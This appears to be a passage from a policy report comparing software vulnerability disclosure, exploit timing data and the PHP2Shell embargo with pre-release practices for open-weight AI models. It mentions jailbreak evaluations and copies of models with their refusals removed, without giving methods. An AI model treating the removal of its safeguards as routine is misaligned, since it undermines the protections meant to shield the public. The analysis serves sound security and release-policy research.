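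Long delays between a patch and the first attack had become rarer by 2023. Google's *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (2024) covers 138 exploited flaws. Attackers used 97 of them (70%) before a patch was available, making them zero-days, and 41 afterward. The share of zero-days had earlier been 61–62%, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Of the 41 flaws exploited after a patch, 12% were exploited within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Only two were first exploited after more than six months, compared with at least a quarter in previous years. Having fewer long delays sharply lowers the mean time to exploitation, even if the typical attack comes only slightly sooner.

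Better detection may also explain part of the trend, as CPO Magazine points out, because the data leaves out zero-days that nobody notices. The number of known zero-days has not surged. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year over the past five years.

### VulnCheck's wider catalogue

VulnCheck collects evidence of exploitation from many organisations, so its catalogue includes many more flaws than Mandiant's studies. It added 495 in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 28.93% of the flaws added in 2025 by the day their CVE entries were published. The share fell to 23.43% for flaws added in the first half of 2026.

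| Time from CVE entry to evidence of exploitation, first half of 2026 | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1–2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2–4 years | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

The median delay fell from 120 days to 80 over the same period. A smaller share of these flaws were zero-days, but attackers seem to have exploited the others sooner. Changes in what the catalogue covers could also have affected both the zero-day share and the median delay. A third of the 2026 additions were flaws in content management systems, the programs that run websites, many of them in WordPress plugins. VulnCheck links the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to security companies starting to assign many more CVE numbers to such plugins.

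These figures do not support Suzu Labs' conclusion that defenders now patch only after the attacker has broken in. More than three quarters of the flaws in the 2026 data had no known attack on or before the day of publication. Even a zero-day has usually been used against only some of the organisations that run the software, and a patch still protects the others.

### How a mean falls below zero

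These averages exclude flaws with no known attack, which are the great majority. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 exploited flaws to its catalogue for every 100 new CVE entries, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023. The 116 flaws that attackers exploited by the day of publication made up about 0.3 of every 100 new entries.

Suppose that software makers disclose 1,000 flaws in a year, and researchers find evidence of attacks on ten. Attackers first exploited four of the ten before the patch (by 100, 60, 30 and 10 days) and six after it (by 2, 5, 10, 20, 33 and 60 days). The mean delay from patch to attack is −7 days, even though six of the ten attacks came after the patch and the median delay is 3.5 days. Both figures leave out the other 990 flaws, for which researchers found no evidence of attacks.

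A single flaw can also change the mean substantially. If an investigator discovers that the flaw with a delay of 5 days was actually first attacked 95 days before its patch, the mean drops to −17, even though attackers' behavior hasn't changed. If someone exploits an eleventh flaw 400 days after its patch, the mean rises to +30. Late exploits like this are especially likely to change the means for recent years, since nobody can yet have observed a two-year delay for a flaw from 2025. VulnCheck warns that its figures for recently published flaws will keep growing for this reason.

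Older figures can be wrong in the opposite direction, overstating the delay. Zero Day Clock's median is 771 days for 2018 and four hours for 2024, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that almost nobody was keeping systematic records of exploitation in 2018. CISA opened its catalogue in November 2021. If that catalogue supplies the earliest date for a flaw from 2018, the measured delay is almost three years or more, regardless of when the attack happened. Zero Day Clock's later rules partly correct for this by taking earlier dates from a database of exploit code. But the appearance of exploit code is a different event from an attack, and Jericho complains that the site never makes clear what it counts as an exploit.

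The choice of flaws can matter just as much. Rapid7 (2023) found a median time to exploitation of one day for 50 of the most notable flaws of 2022. Fast attacks help make a flaw notable, so such a sample will nearly always look alarming. It is useful for an organisation planning for the worst flaws of the year, but not for estimating what happens to an ordinary one.

### Following more than the known victims

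One way to avoid the selection effect is to track all disclosed flaws. Householder and colleagues followed 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164, or 4.2%. The median delay before an exploit came out was two days, and the mean was 91. If exploits had appeared at a constant daily rate, a mean of 91 days would imply a median of about 63. Instead, many exploits appeared near the start and a small number appeared very late.

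Unit 42 matched 11,079 public exploits with CVE numbers and found that 14% were published before the patch and 50% within a month after it. In another sample, Kenna Security's *The Flaw of Averages in Averaging Flaws* found that a quarter of the flaws had exploit code before the patch. But Mandiant knew of no exploitation for 72% of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had a public exploit, Help Net Security reported.

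Bilge and Dumitras, in *Before We Knew It*, looked for attacks that nobody had noticed at the time. They worked at the antivirus company Symantec and had records from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) explains that they identified the malicious files that exploited each known flaw, then searched older records to see when those files had first appeared. If a file was on someone's computer before the flaw was disclosed, the attack had used a zero-day.

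They found 18 such flaws, including 11 not previously known to be zero-days. eWeek reported that the attacks began 312 days before disclosure on average, with a range from 19 days to 30 months. The method would miss attacks that left no recognisable file, so 18 is a minimum. The 312-day average in the Symantec data casts doubt on Zero Day Clock's rule of discarding any exploit dated more than 180 days before disclosure. The site bases that rule on the claim that real zero-day campaigns typically start 30 to 90 days before disclosure.

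According to the abstract that Schneier reprinted in *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (2012), the volume of attacks on the zero-day flaws studied rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. A few skilled attackers had used the flaws quietly, and many others joined in once the details were public. The date of the first attack therefore gives little idea of when most victims were hit.

Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* found that attacks on 473 exploited flaws from 2019 spread more slowly. The first attack came within 30 days of the patch for 44% of the flaws, but attacks took about two and a half months to reach half their peak spread. Most of the flaws were never widely exploited.

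### How long organisations take to install fixes

Defenders in the same Cyentia study fixed half of their vulnerable machines within a month of the patch. If they fixed a constant fraction of the remaining machines each day, the share still unfixed after *t* days would be 0.5^(*t*/30), or 93% after three days and 85% after a week. An attacker who starts on the third day would find nearly all the targets still unpatched, even though the typical organisation is ahead of the typical attacker over the following months.

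Other measurements are less favourable. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* says that most large companies need about five months to halve their current exposure. That figure covers the whole backlog, including flaws that companies have sensibly put off, so it need not conflict with the one-month figure for flaws under attack. Companies can be slow to patch network equipment even when the danger is obvious. Tenable (2025) looked at flaws in Citrix appliances that the maker patched in January 2024, a few months after attackers had widely exploited another flaw in the same products. Consulting firms, the fastest industry, took an average of 160 days to fix the flaws.

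Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* used records from 10,000 organisations to compare how quickly organisations fixed 52 prominent flaws with how quickly attackers exploited them. Organisations were slower in 88% of cases. Attackers were already exploiting half of the flaws before disclosure, so organisations could not have fixed those in time. Of the other 26, attackers were faster on about 20. Qualys sells software for managing flaws and chose famous cases, but the result is still discouraging for flaws that organisations had a chance to fix first.

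The US government has reacted to the short delays. Reuters reported on 1 May 2026 that CISA was considering cutting its standard deadline for fixing exploited flaws from two weeks to three days, according to Suzu Labs. VulnCheck reports that a CISA directive now recommends patching within three days in the most urgent cases. The directive takes into account whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and whether the machine is exposed to the internet.

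### What AI has changed so far

Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from 63 days to 5 between 2018 and 2023, mostly before AI models could do much hacking, so AI cannot be the main cause of that decline. In its 2025 investigations, Mandiant found attackers using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malicious software. But its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the vast majority of breaches to ordinary human and technical failures, and does not describe 2025 as the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI".

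Several sources report faster attacks since then. In March, Mechler and Lister (2026) wrote in *Cloud Threat Horizons* that the time defenders have to act is "shrinking fast". Rapid7 found that confirmed exploitation of severe new flaws rose from 71 cases in 2024 to 146 in 2025, while the median time to a CISA listing fell from 8.5 days to 5. That drop may only mean that CISA was listing flaws faster. Suzu Labs reports that LiteLLM, a program that connects software to AI models, was attacked within 36 hours of a security advisory in 2026. This evidence doesn't show how much AI contributed to the attacks.

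New CVE entries rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, but exploited flaws rose only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

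VulnCheck concludes that the effect of AI on discovery has been "real but modest", but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The 1,061 flaws credited to AI are equivalent to only about 3% of the new entries, so either AI explains little of the increase or many finders did not mention using it. Most AI discoveries are also still unpublished, and few attackers could have exploited flaws whose details were secret. Anthropic had announced 23,019 findings, of which VulnCheck could trace 126 to CVE entries and one to a known attack.

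The data also stop at the end of June, before the release of GLM-5.3 and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC dates from September. Time to exploit may be a poor way to detect that rise, because those attacks used no new weaknesses, and reusing a flaw does not change the date it was first exploited. If AI makes it easy to write exploits for old and neglected flaws, the average time to exploit could even increase while attacks become more common.

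### What the record suggests about other releases

Software flaws and model weights differ in many ways, but publishing either gives everyone the same material at once and can't be undone. The software record suggests that the delay before misuse will vary enormously. Some cases will come on the first day or earlier, others will come after years, and many will have no known misuse. The mean delay is therefore almost useless for planning, and the share of cases that come before a given day is more informative. In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, a defence that took 31 days to put in place would have been too late for 39% of the flaws that attackers exploited.

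Someone who checked each of those flaws a month after publication would have found no evidence of exploitation for 61% of them, because the evidence appeared later. The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is therefore weak evidence that the release was safe.

Published exploit code seems to shorten the delay before attacks, at least when it comes out before the patch. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* studied flaws from 2017 to 2020 using data from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Organisations also fixed these flaws about ten days more slowly, although supporters of early publication argue that it pushes them to patch faster. In the earlier volume, attackers kept the advantage for 12 of the first 15 months when exploit code came before the patch, compared with 9 for exploited flaws in general.

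Attackers may have exploited some of these flaws even if the code had not been published. Cyentia reports that it tested other explanations and ruled them out. Mandiant's data are more mixed. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws that attackers exploited within two days of the code's publication, but Mandiant's analysis of 2023 found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks.

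Difficulty explains some of the variation in how soon flaws are exploited. In 2023, attackers quickly used public code against a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin because they could automate the attack on many sites. They took much longer to exploit a Fortinet flaw with just as much publicity and public code, because an exploit had to get past several layers of protection on each device. A tool speeds up misuse most when it removes the last hard step. A copy of an open-weight model with its refusals removed does this only if refusals were the main obstacle, and they were not for the attackers who used ARTEX.

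## What embargoes achieve in software security

Attackers exploited many of the flaws in that record before a patch existed. Coordinated disclosure is the software industry's main way of getting the patch out first. It relies on an embargo, in which everyone who knows about a flaw agrees to keep it secret until a fix is ready or a set date arrives.

### Private reports and public deadlines

The process usually has four steps:

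1. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, or to a coordinator if several makers have to fix it.
2. The researcher sets a deadline, or the two sides agree on a publication date.
3. The maker writes and tests a fix. Companies that distribute or host the software may get it early, under embargo, so that they can prepare their own updates.
4. On the agreed date, the maker releases the patch and an advisory describing the flaw. The researcher usually publishes an account too.

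The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) recommends releasing the fixed version before publishing the security advisory. Once the advisory is public, any attacker can read the details of the vulnerability.

Two well-known sets of deadlines come from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software.

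| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deadline | 45 days after the first report | 90 days after the report |
| Maker patches in time | Publishes when the maker does, or by day 45 | Publishes technical details 30 days after the patch |
| No patch by the deadline | Publishes anyway | Publishes at once, or allows 14 more days if a patch is close |
| Attackers already using the flaw | May publish sooner | Shortens the deadline to 7 days |

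Project Zero's extra 30 days give users time to install the patch. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the maker, the affected product and the date the 90 days end, but still withholds the technical details. The early notice is mainly for companies that build other makers' code into their own products and are often slow to pass on a fix.

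Embargoes have deadlines because software makers have little incentive to fix a flaw while it is secret. The maker pays for the fix, but customers suffer most of the damage from an attack, and they can't demand a patch for a flaw they don't know about. Meanwhile, an attacker may find the same flaw.

### Whether publicity speeds up patches

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), describes the effect as a rise of nearly two and a half times in a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment.

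A faster patch does not necessarily make users safer. Suppose a software maker would take 60 days to patch a secret flaw and 31 days to patch a public one. Instant disclosure would bring the patch 29 days sooner, but attackers would know about the flaw for 31 days before anyone could install a patch. If a 45-day disclosure deadline led the same maker to finish on day 45, the patch would come 15 days sooner than with no deadline, and the flaw would not become public before the patch was available.

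Arora and colleagues give only indirect evidence on whether software makers respond to a deadline in this way. Makers patched flaws faster when CERT/CC had handled them. The deadline may be the reason, but the researchers suggest that CERT/CC's contacts with makers and its analysis of the flaws also helped.

A simple comparison of public and private reports points the other way. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted data the same researchers released on flaws from 2001 to 2003, and the plot does not support the popular belief that makers fix public flaws sooner. Both results can be right. If researchers report the most serious flaws privately and makers fix serious flaws first, fixes for privately reported flaws will look faster even though publicity speeds up the patch for any given flaw. Arora and colleagues did find that makers patched severe flaws more quickly, so the estimate that allows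 for severity is more convincing. But nobody assigned flaws to public or private disclosure at random, so some other difference between the two groups could still explain part of the effect.

Project Zero's record is the best evidence on deadlines. In *A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics* (2022), Ryan Schoen counted 376 flaws that the team had reported under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 of them (93%). The average time to a fix was 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier, and only one flaw missed its deadline that year. Project Zero mostly reports to large companies with security staff, and the figures show that such companies can usually meet a 90-day deadline. They don't show how much longer fixes would take without a deadline, because Project Zero had no comparison group.

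### Whether secrecy reduces attacks

Studies agree less on how disclosure affects attacks. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, found that disclosure increased the frequency of attacks, which then fell over time. Three of the same researchers, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), found in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* that flaws attracted the most attacks, on average, once they were both public and patched. Attacks spiked and then gradually declined when a maker patched a flaw that had been secret, but a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks.

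The spike occurs because a patch shows attackers what the maker changed, and therefore where the flaw was. Even when an embargo ends with a patch, attackers still gain information they can use against users who update late.

*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) uses security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company to compare flaws disclosed immediately with those that went through a coordinated process. After immediate disclosure, attacks began to spread sooner and reached slightly more of the target systems, but the total volume of attacks was slightly lower.

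The findings conflict on the volume of attacks, possibly because the studies measured different things. A single attacker who tries the same decoy a thousand times, for example, raises the volume without reaching any new target. Makers and users may also react faster to an immediate disclosure, so attackers give up sooner. The timing and reach of attacks probably matter more to defenders than the total number of attempts, and Ransbotham and Mitra's results favour a period of secrecy on both, though only modestly on reach. All these data are from the 2000s, when finding a flaw and writing an exploit took much more skilled labour than they do now.

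### PHP2Shell: a secret kept for ten weeks

A much more recent case shows how an embargo works when researchers have AI. In October 2026, the PHP project patched two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP runs some 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026).

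PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since 2024. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs while fixing a problem found in an outside audit. When PHP ran out of memory, it could leave internal data half-finished and then treat it as valid. Nobody had found a practical way to attack this. Each proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing software, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not choose one. Work stopped and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

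The flaw became the team's top priority on 11 August 2026, when the security company Calif showed that attackers could use it to take over a server. Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, and Whittaker writes that the company had used AI. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw | 0 |
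| 24 August | Wiz, another security company, reports it | 13 |
| 25 September | Developers open a proposed fix for review | 45 |
| 18 October | Developers finish the fix | 68 |
| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks | 70 |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches, a day early | 71 |

The dates of the fix come from *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). Alexandre Daubois, a member of that team, adds that the fix changed 390 files because so much of PHP's code relied on the old way of handling memory.

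### The leak and the early release

The embargo broke two days before its planned end. According to Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026), the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, with the wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score but no technical details. About five hours later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, then deleted it, but copies spread. Another security company, watchTowr, publicly confirmed that the flaws were real.

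PHP moved the release of the fix from 22 to 21 October. It did not publish immediately because distributors, who package PHP for different operating systems, were still preparing their updates. Without those packages, many users would have had no easy way to install the fix.

In the meantime, defenders had to rely on rumours, which Daubois says were right about the danger but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated advice was to switch off a setting that mattered only for the second flaw. None of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the temporary measure that PHP's advisory listed first for the other flaw, which was easier to trigger. Someone who followed the popular advice could have felt safe while still exposed to that flaw.

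Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, published fixed versions of PHP at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the official release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other companies had confirmed attacks in the wild, and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) sided with Adermann, arguing that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

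Later evidence partly supports both men. Amazon found attempts to exploit the flaws as early as 17 October, three days before the leak, so somebody outside the circle probably did know something. But no attempt before the release is known to have succeeded. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the first related activity on its sensors to 08:36 on 21 October, less than an hour after Chainguard's release. An attacker could have compared the fixed version with the old one to find the flaws, but the scanner's name contained only a catalogue number that had already leaked, so the timing is weak evidence that Chainguard's decision helped attackers.

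### Millions of attempts and a few successes

Some organisations took precautions rather than wait to see what happened. Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) says that European governments took servers offline, and Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that Japanese banks did the same.

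The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the PHP bug by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. The main obstacle was a standard protection that places a program's data at unpredictable addresses in memory. Many of the exploits posted online worked only in laboratory conditions or not at all, as Greig (2026) reports in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability of exploits*.

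The first confirmed successful attacks were on decoys, servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on unpatched decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. As of the afternoon of 26 October, nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation. By then, Sophos had retracted its report of successful exploitation, and Unit 42 had retracted its claim linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws. GreyNoise saw its first successful attack on 28 October, also on its own vulnerable sensors.

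The time to exploit for PHP2Shell is therefore −4 days if a failed attempt counts, at most 5 days if a successful attack on a decoy counts, and unknown if only a successful attack on a real victim counts.

The danger was real, although Irei asked in December whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. VulnCheck had found a way around the memory protection within two days of the patch, and Dan Guido, who runs the security company Trail of Bits, said his company's unpublished exploit worked on ordinary production servers. Organisations that went offline could not have known that attackers would take longer to develop a working exploit.

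Whittaker gives the embargo much of the credit for the lack of mass attacks, but says defenders were also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. The evidence for luck is stronger. On 22 October, the day after the patches, the scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on fixed ones. Attackers with a reliable exploit that day would have had plenty of targets. The embargo's clearer achievement was that a tested patch existed when the flaws leaked. If they had leaked in early September, owners could only have used stopgaps or gone offline.

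### When an embargo is worth keeping

Keeping a vulnerability secret helps defenders only if someone can produce a fix in the meantime. Between 2024 and August 2026, PHP's developers had secrecy but hadn't agreed on a solution, and users gained nothing from the wait. After the August reports, the same team produced a fix in under ten weeks. A working attack, extra staff and the prospect of publication all arrived within a few months, so this case can't show how much a deadline alone would have achieved.

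This case shows that one deadline will not suit every flaw. CERT/CC's standard 45 days, counted from 11 August, would have ended on 25 September, the day the developers opened their proposed fix for review. Project Zero's 90 days would have lasted until 9 November. A shorter deadline might have made the team work faster, but it might also have produced a worse patch, because the fix changed 390 files. Since 1 July the team had also worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The Foundation links the rising number of reports to AI.

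An embargo is also less likely to leak when fewer people know about it. If each of *k* organisations has an independent chance *r* of leaking the secret on any day, the chance that it stays secret for *n* days is (1 − *r*)^(*kn*). With an invented daily risk of 0.1%, five organisations would keep the secret for two weeks about 93% of the time, and 100 organisations about 25% of the time. Adermann put the number of vendors in the PHP embargo at close to 100. Leaving most of them out would have made a leak less likely, but their customers would have had no update ready on the day of release. One compromise is for the software's maker and the people who reported the flaw to work alone until the fix is nearly finished, and to tell everyone else shortly before publication.

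Limiting who knows about a flaw does not stop outsiders from finding it. Lorenc says that Chainguard found the PHP flaw in one night by giving a leading AI model a basic request to look for bad flaws in PHP. The discovery was only partly independent, because one of the original researchers had told Chainguard that day that something was coming in PHP. But Calif and OpenAI had reported the same problem on the same day, and Wiz did so within two weeks. When several groups can find a flaw that quickly, attackers probably can too, and each extra week of secrecy protects users less than it did when such discoveries were rare.

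A fixed end date stops the maker from postponing the fix indefinitely and lets distributors and hosting companies arrange for staff to be available. The participants also need to agree in advance on what would end the embargo early. Lorenc and Adermann disagreed about whether attempted attacks were enough to end it early, and about whether Chainguard had told the group in time. It would have been more useful to settle both points in a written rule before 21 October than to argue about them afterwards.

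Finally, users have to be able to act when the embargo ends. Large hosting companies could install the PHP fix for many customers at once, which is why the researchers and the Foundation brought them in early. Security companies could also block attacks on servers that had not been updated. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company's filter was active almost four hours before PHP released the patch and blocked 17 addresses before the flaws were in the public catalogue. Owners of neglected websites without such protection gained little from the ten weeks of secrecy.

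Even owners who updated promptly in October had to update again in November. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP patched seven more critical flaws that month, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. The developers had finished the original fix two days before the leak, so the early release is unlikely to have caused the mistake.

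## Which pre-release practices the evidence supports for model weights

A software embargo is useful when someone can write a fix during the embargo and users can install it afterwards. Delaying the release of model weights also gives people time to fix problems, but no update can reach the copies that users download after release. The case for a delay therefore depends on what someone can fix before release.

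### Where the software analogy fails

Shevlane and Dafoe examined the analogy with computer security in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), after OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for much of 2019. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on that field. Aaron Gokaslan, who had rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 with a fellow student, pointed out that software embargoes often last only about a month.

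Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they can't use it. The attackers who gain most can apply published research but couldn't produce it themselves. Defenders gain if an effective solution exists and they can spread it easily.

Software flaws largely meet both of the defenders' conditions. A maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

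Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often resemble the locks more than the software, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People can't easily stop trusting familiar voices, and that trust is useful. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress.

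The software record since then weakens the contrast. PHP's developers needed ten weeks to fix one flaw, and a day after the release most servers were still running vulnerable versions. People who use models for hacking also target software, which its makers can patch. The argument about social habits applies better to fraud and to sexual images of real people, for which no patch exists.

The more basic difference is that an advisory describes a flaw in an existing program, which the program's maker can repair, while releasing an open-weight model creates the danger itself.

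| | Embargo on a software flaw | Hold on model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kept back | Details of the flaw | The weights |
| What people can fix in the meantime | The flawed program | The model, or its likely targets |
| What they can fix afterwards | The flawed program, by update | Only the likely targets |
| What can end the benefit early | A leak, or someone else finding the flaw | A leak, or someone else releasing a similar model |

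A hold in which the developer changes nothing and defenders do nothing only postpones the harm.

### A minimum period for outside testers

A guaranteed testing period before release would let outsiders report problems while the developer can still act on them. Past evaluations show how long developers would have had to hold back the weights for each evaluation's results to come out first.

| Evaluation | Days from first access to publication | Hold the model had, in days |
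|---|---|---|
| KELA, jailbreaks of DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 0 |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's hacking ability | 7 | 11 |
| Cisco, jailbreaks of DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 0 |
| Agarwal, safety audit of Kimi K3 | 25 | 11 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 34 | 3 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.3's hacking ability | 34 | 11 or 14 |
| SaferAI, GLM-5.2 | About 53 | 3 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, GLM-5.3 | 77 | 11 or 14 |

To finish before release, each evaluation needed the developer to hold back the weights for at least a day longer than the figure in the middle column. Only the joint test of Kimi K3 got such a delay. Finishing before the first copy with the safeguards removed would have required almost as long a delay, since such a copy can appear a day after the weights.

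CAISI has the most consistent record, with reports on six new open-weight models from DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.3. A 30-day hold would have been long enough for the reports on Kimi K3 and possibly DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a 41-day hold would have been long enough for all six.

These figures probably overstate the time CAISI needs, because they include the wait before publication, which was nine days for GLM-5.2. Evaluators may also work faster to a deadline, since the quickest of the six reports covered a model with an announced date for releasing its weights.

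However, fast evaluations can be narrow or inaccurate. The Kimi K3 report covered only hacking, and the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 gave a score about a fourteenth of the corrected one. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that more time lets evaluators design tests for a particular model, find errors in their setup and rerun the tests, as the Japanese institute had to do.

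Outsiders rarely get that much time even with hosted models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked only some of the entries, but most entries quote the original documents.

| Hosted model | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
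| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks of testing, with access from 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Another evaluator, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Kimi K3's 11 days were fairly generous by this standard, but an open-weight developer has more reason to allow a long test because it can't repair the model after release.

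A four-week wait before releasing weights seems a reasonable minimum for a model that may have dangerous abilities. It would have covered CAISI's work on GLM-5.2, though not the time CAISI took to publish. The main objection is that a waiting period does not oblige anyone to evaluate the model. No independent safety evaluation of GLM-5.3 appeared during its waiting period, which was longer than the two governments had needed to evaluate Kimi K3.

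### Hosted access before the weights

Opening a hosted service before releasing the weights gives outsiders something to test and gives the developer a record of how people use the model. Casper and colleagues recommend research on such staged releases because a developer can notice unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls access. Outside testers can use this time, as they did with Kimi K3. Among the releases of 2025 and 2026, there is no clear example of a developer changing the weights because of something it saw during the hosted stage.

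Testing a hosted service is also an imperfect substitute for testing the weights. Moonshot's filter, which is not included in the download, blocked most of Agarwal's biology questions. Charnock and colleagues add that request limits can prevent evaluators from collecting enough results to be statistically useful. The developer could solve both problems by giving evaluators either unfiltered access with higher limits or the weights themselves.

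Companies usually hesitate to share weights because evaluators might leak them or expose trade secrets. A developer that intends to publish the weights in four weeks has much less to lose. A leak would make the weights public early, as happened with Stable Diffusion, but would not reveal anything the developer had planned to keep secret. Open-weight developers should therefore find it easier to give a few evaluators early access to the weights than competitors that only host their models do. Such access is also the only way outsiders can run a removal test before release.

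### Early access for defenders

Defenders with early access to a model can use it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers have it. The best evidence for this practice is the thousands of flaws that Z.AI's partners and trusted users of Anthropic's Mythos found before GLM-5.3's weights came out, though it is unclear how many were fixed in time.

Someone also has to choose the early-access partners, and may leave out a small software project that attackers later target. Offering to scan projects for their maintainers, as Z.AI did, reaches more projects than giving maintainers the model.

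Defenders usually get a longer warning from hosted models, because an open-weight model is likely to match a leading hosted model's new ability some months later. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate is a range because UK AISI used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. In simulated network attacks, which require planning over many steps, it did about as well as a hosted model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests.

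Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar figure. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used general benchmark scores and calculated a lag of only about three months. The best open-weight model in that comparison was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had removed hacking material from the model's training data, so the model may lag further behind in hacking than in general ability.

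A two-week hold adds little to this warning time. If the lag is four to seven months, 14 more days lengthen it by 7–12%. A short hold is useful because it lets people examine the model about to be released. General preparation, such as installing updates and replacing old systems, has to start earlier, when the hosted model appears.

The lag is also an average over past releases and could change without notice. UK AISI warned that its figures do not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two hosted models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. By the time an ability reaches open-weight models, it may be cheap enough for attackers to use far more often.

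### Testing deliberately modified versions

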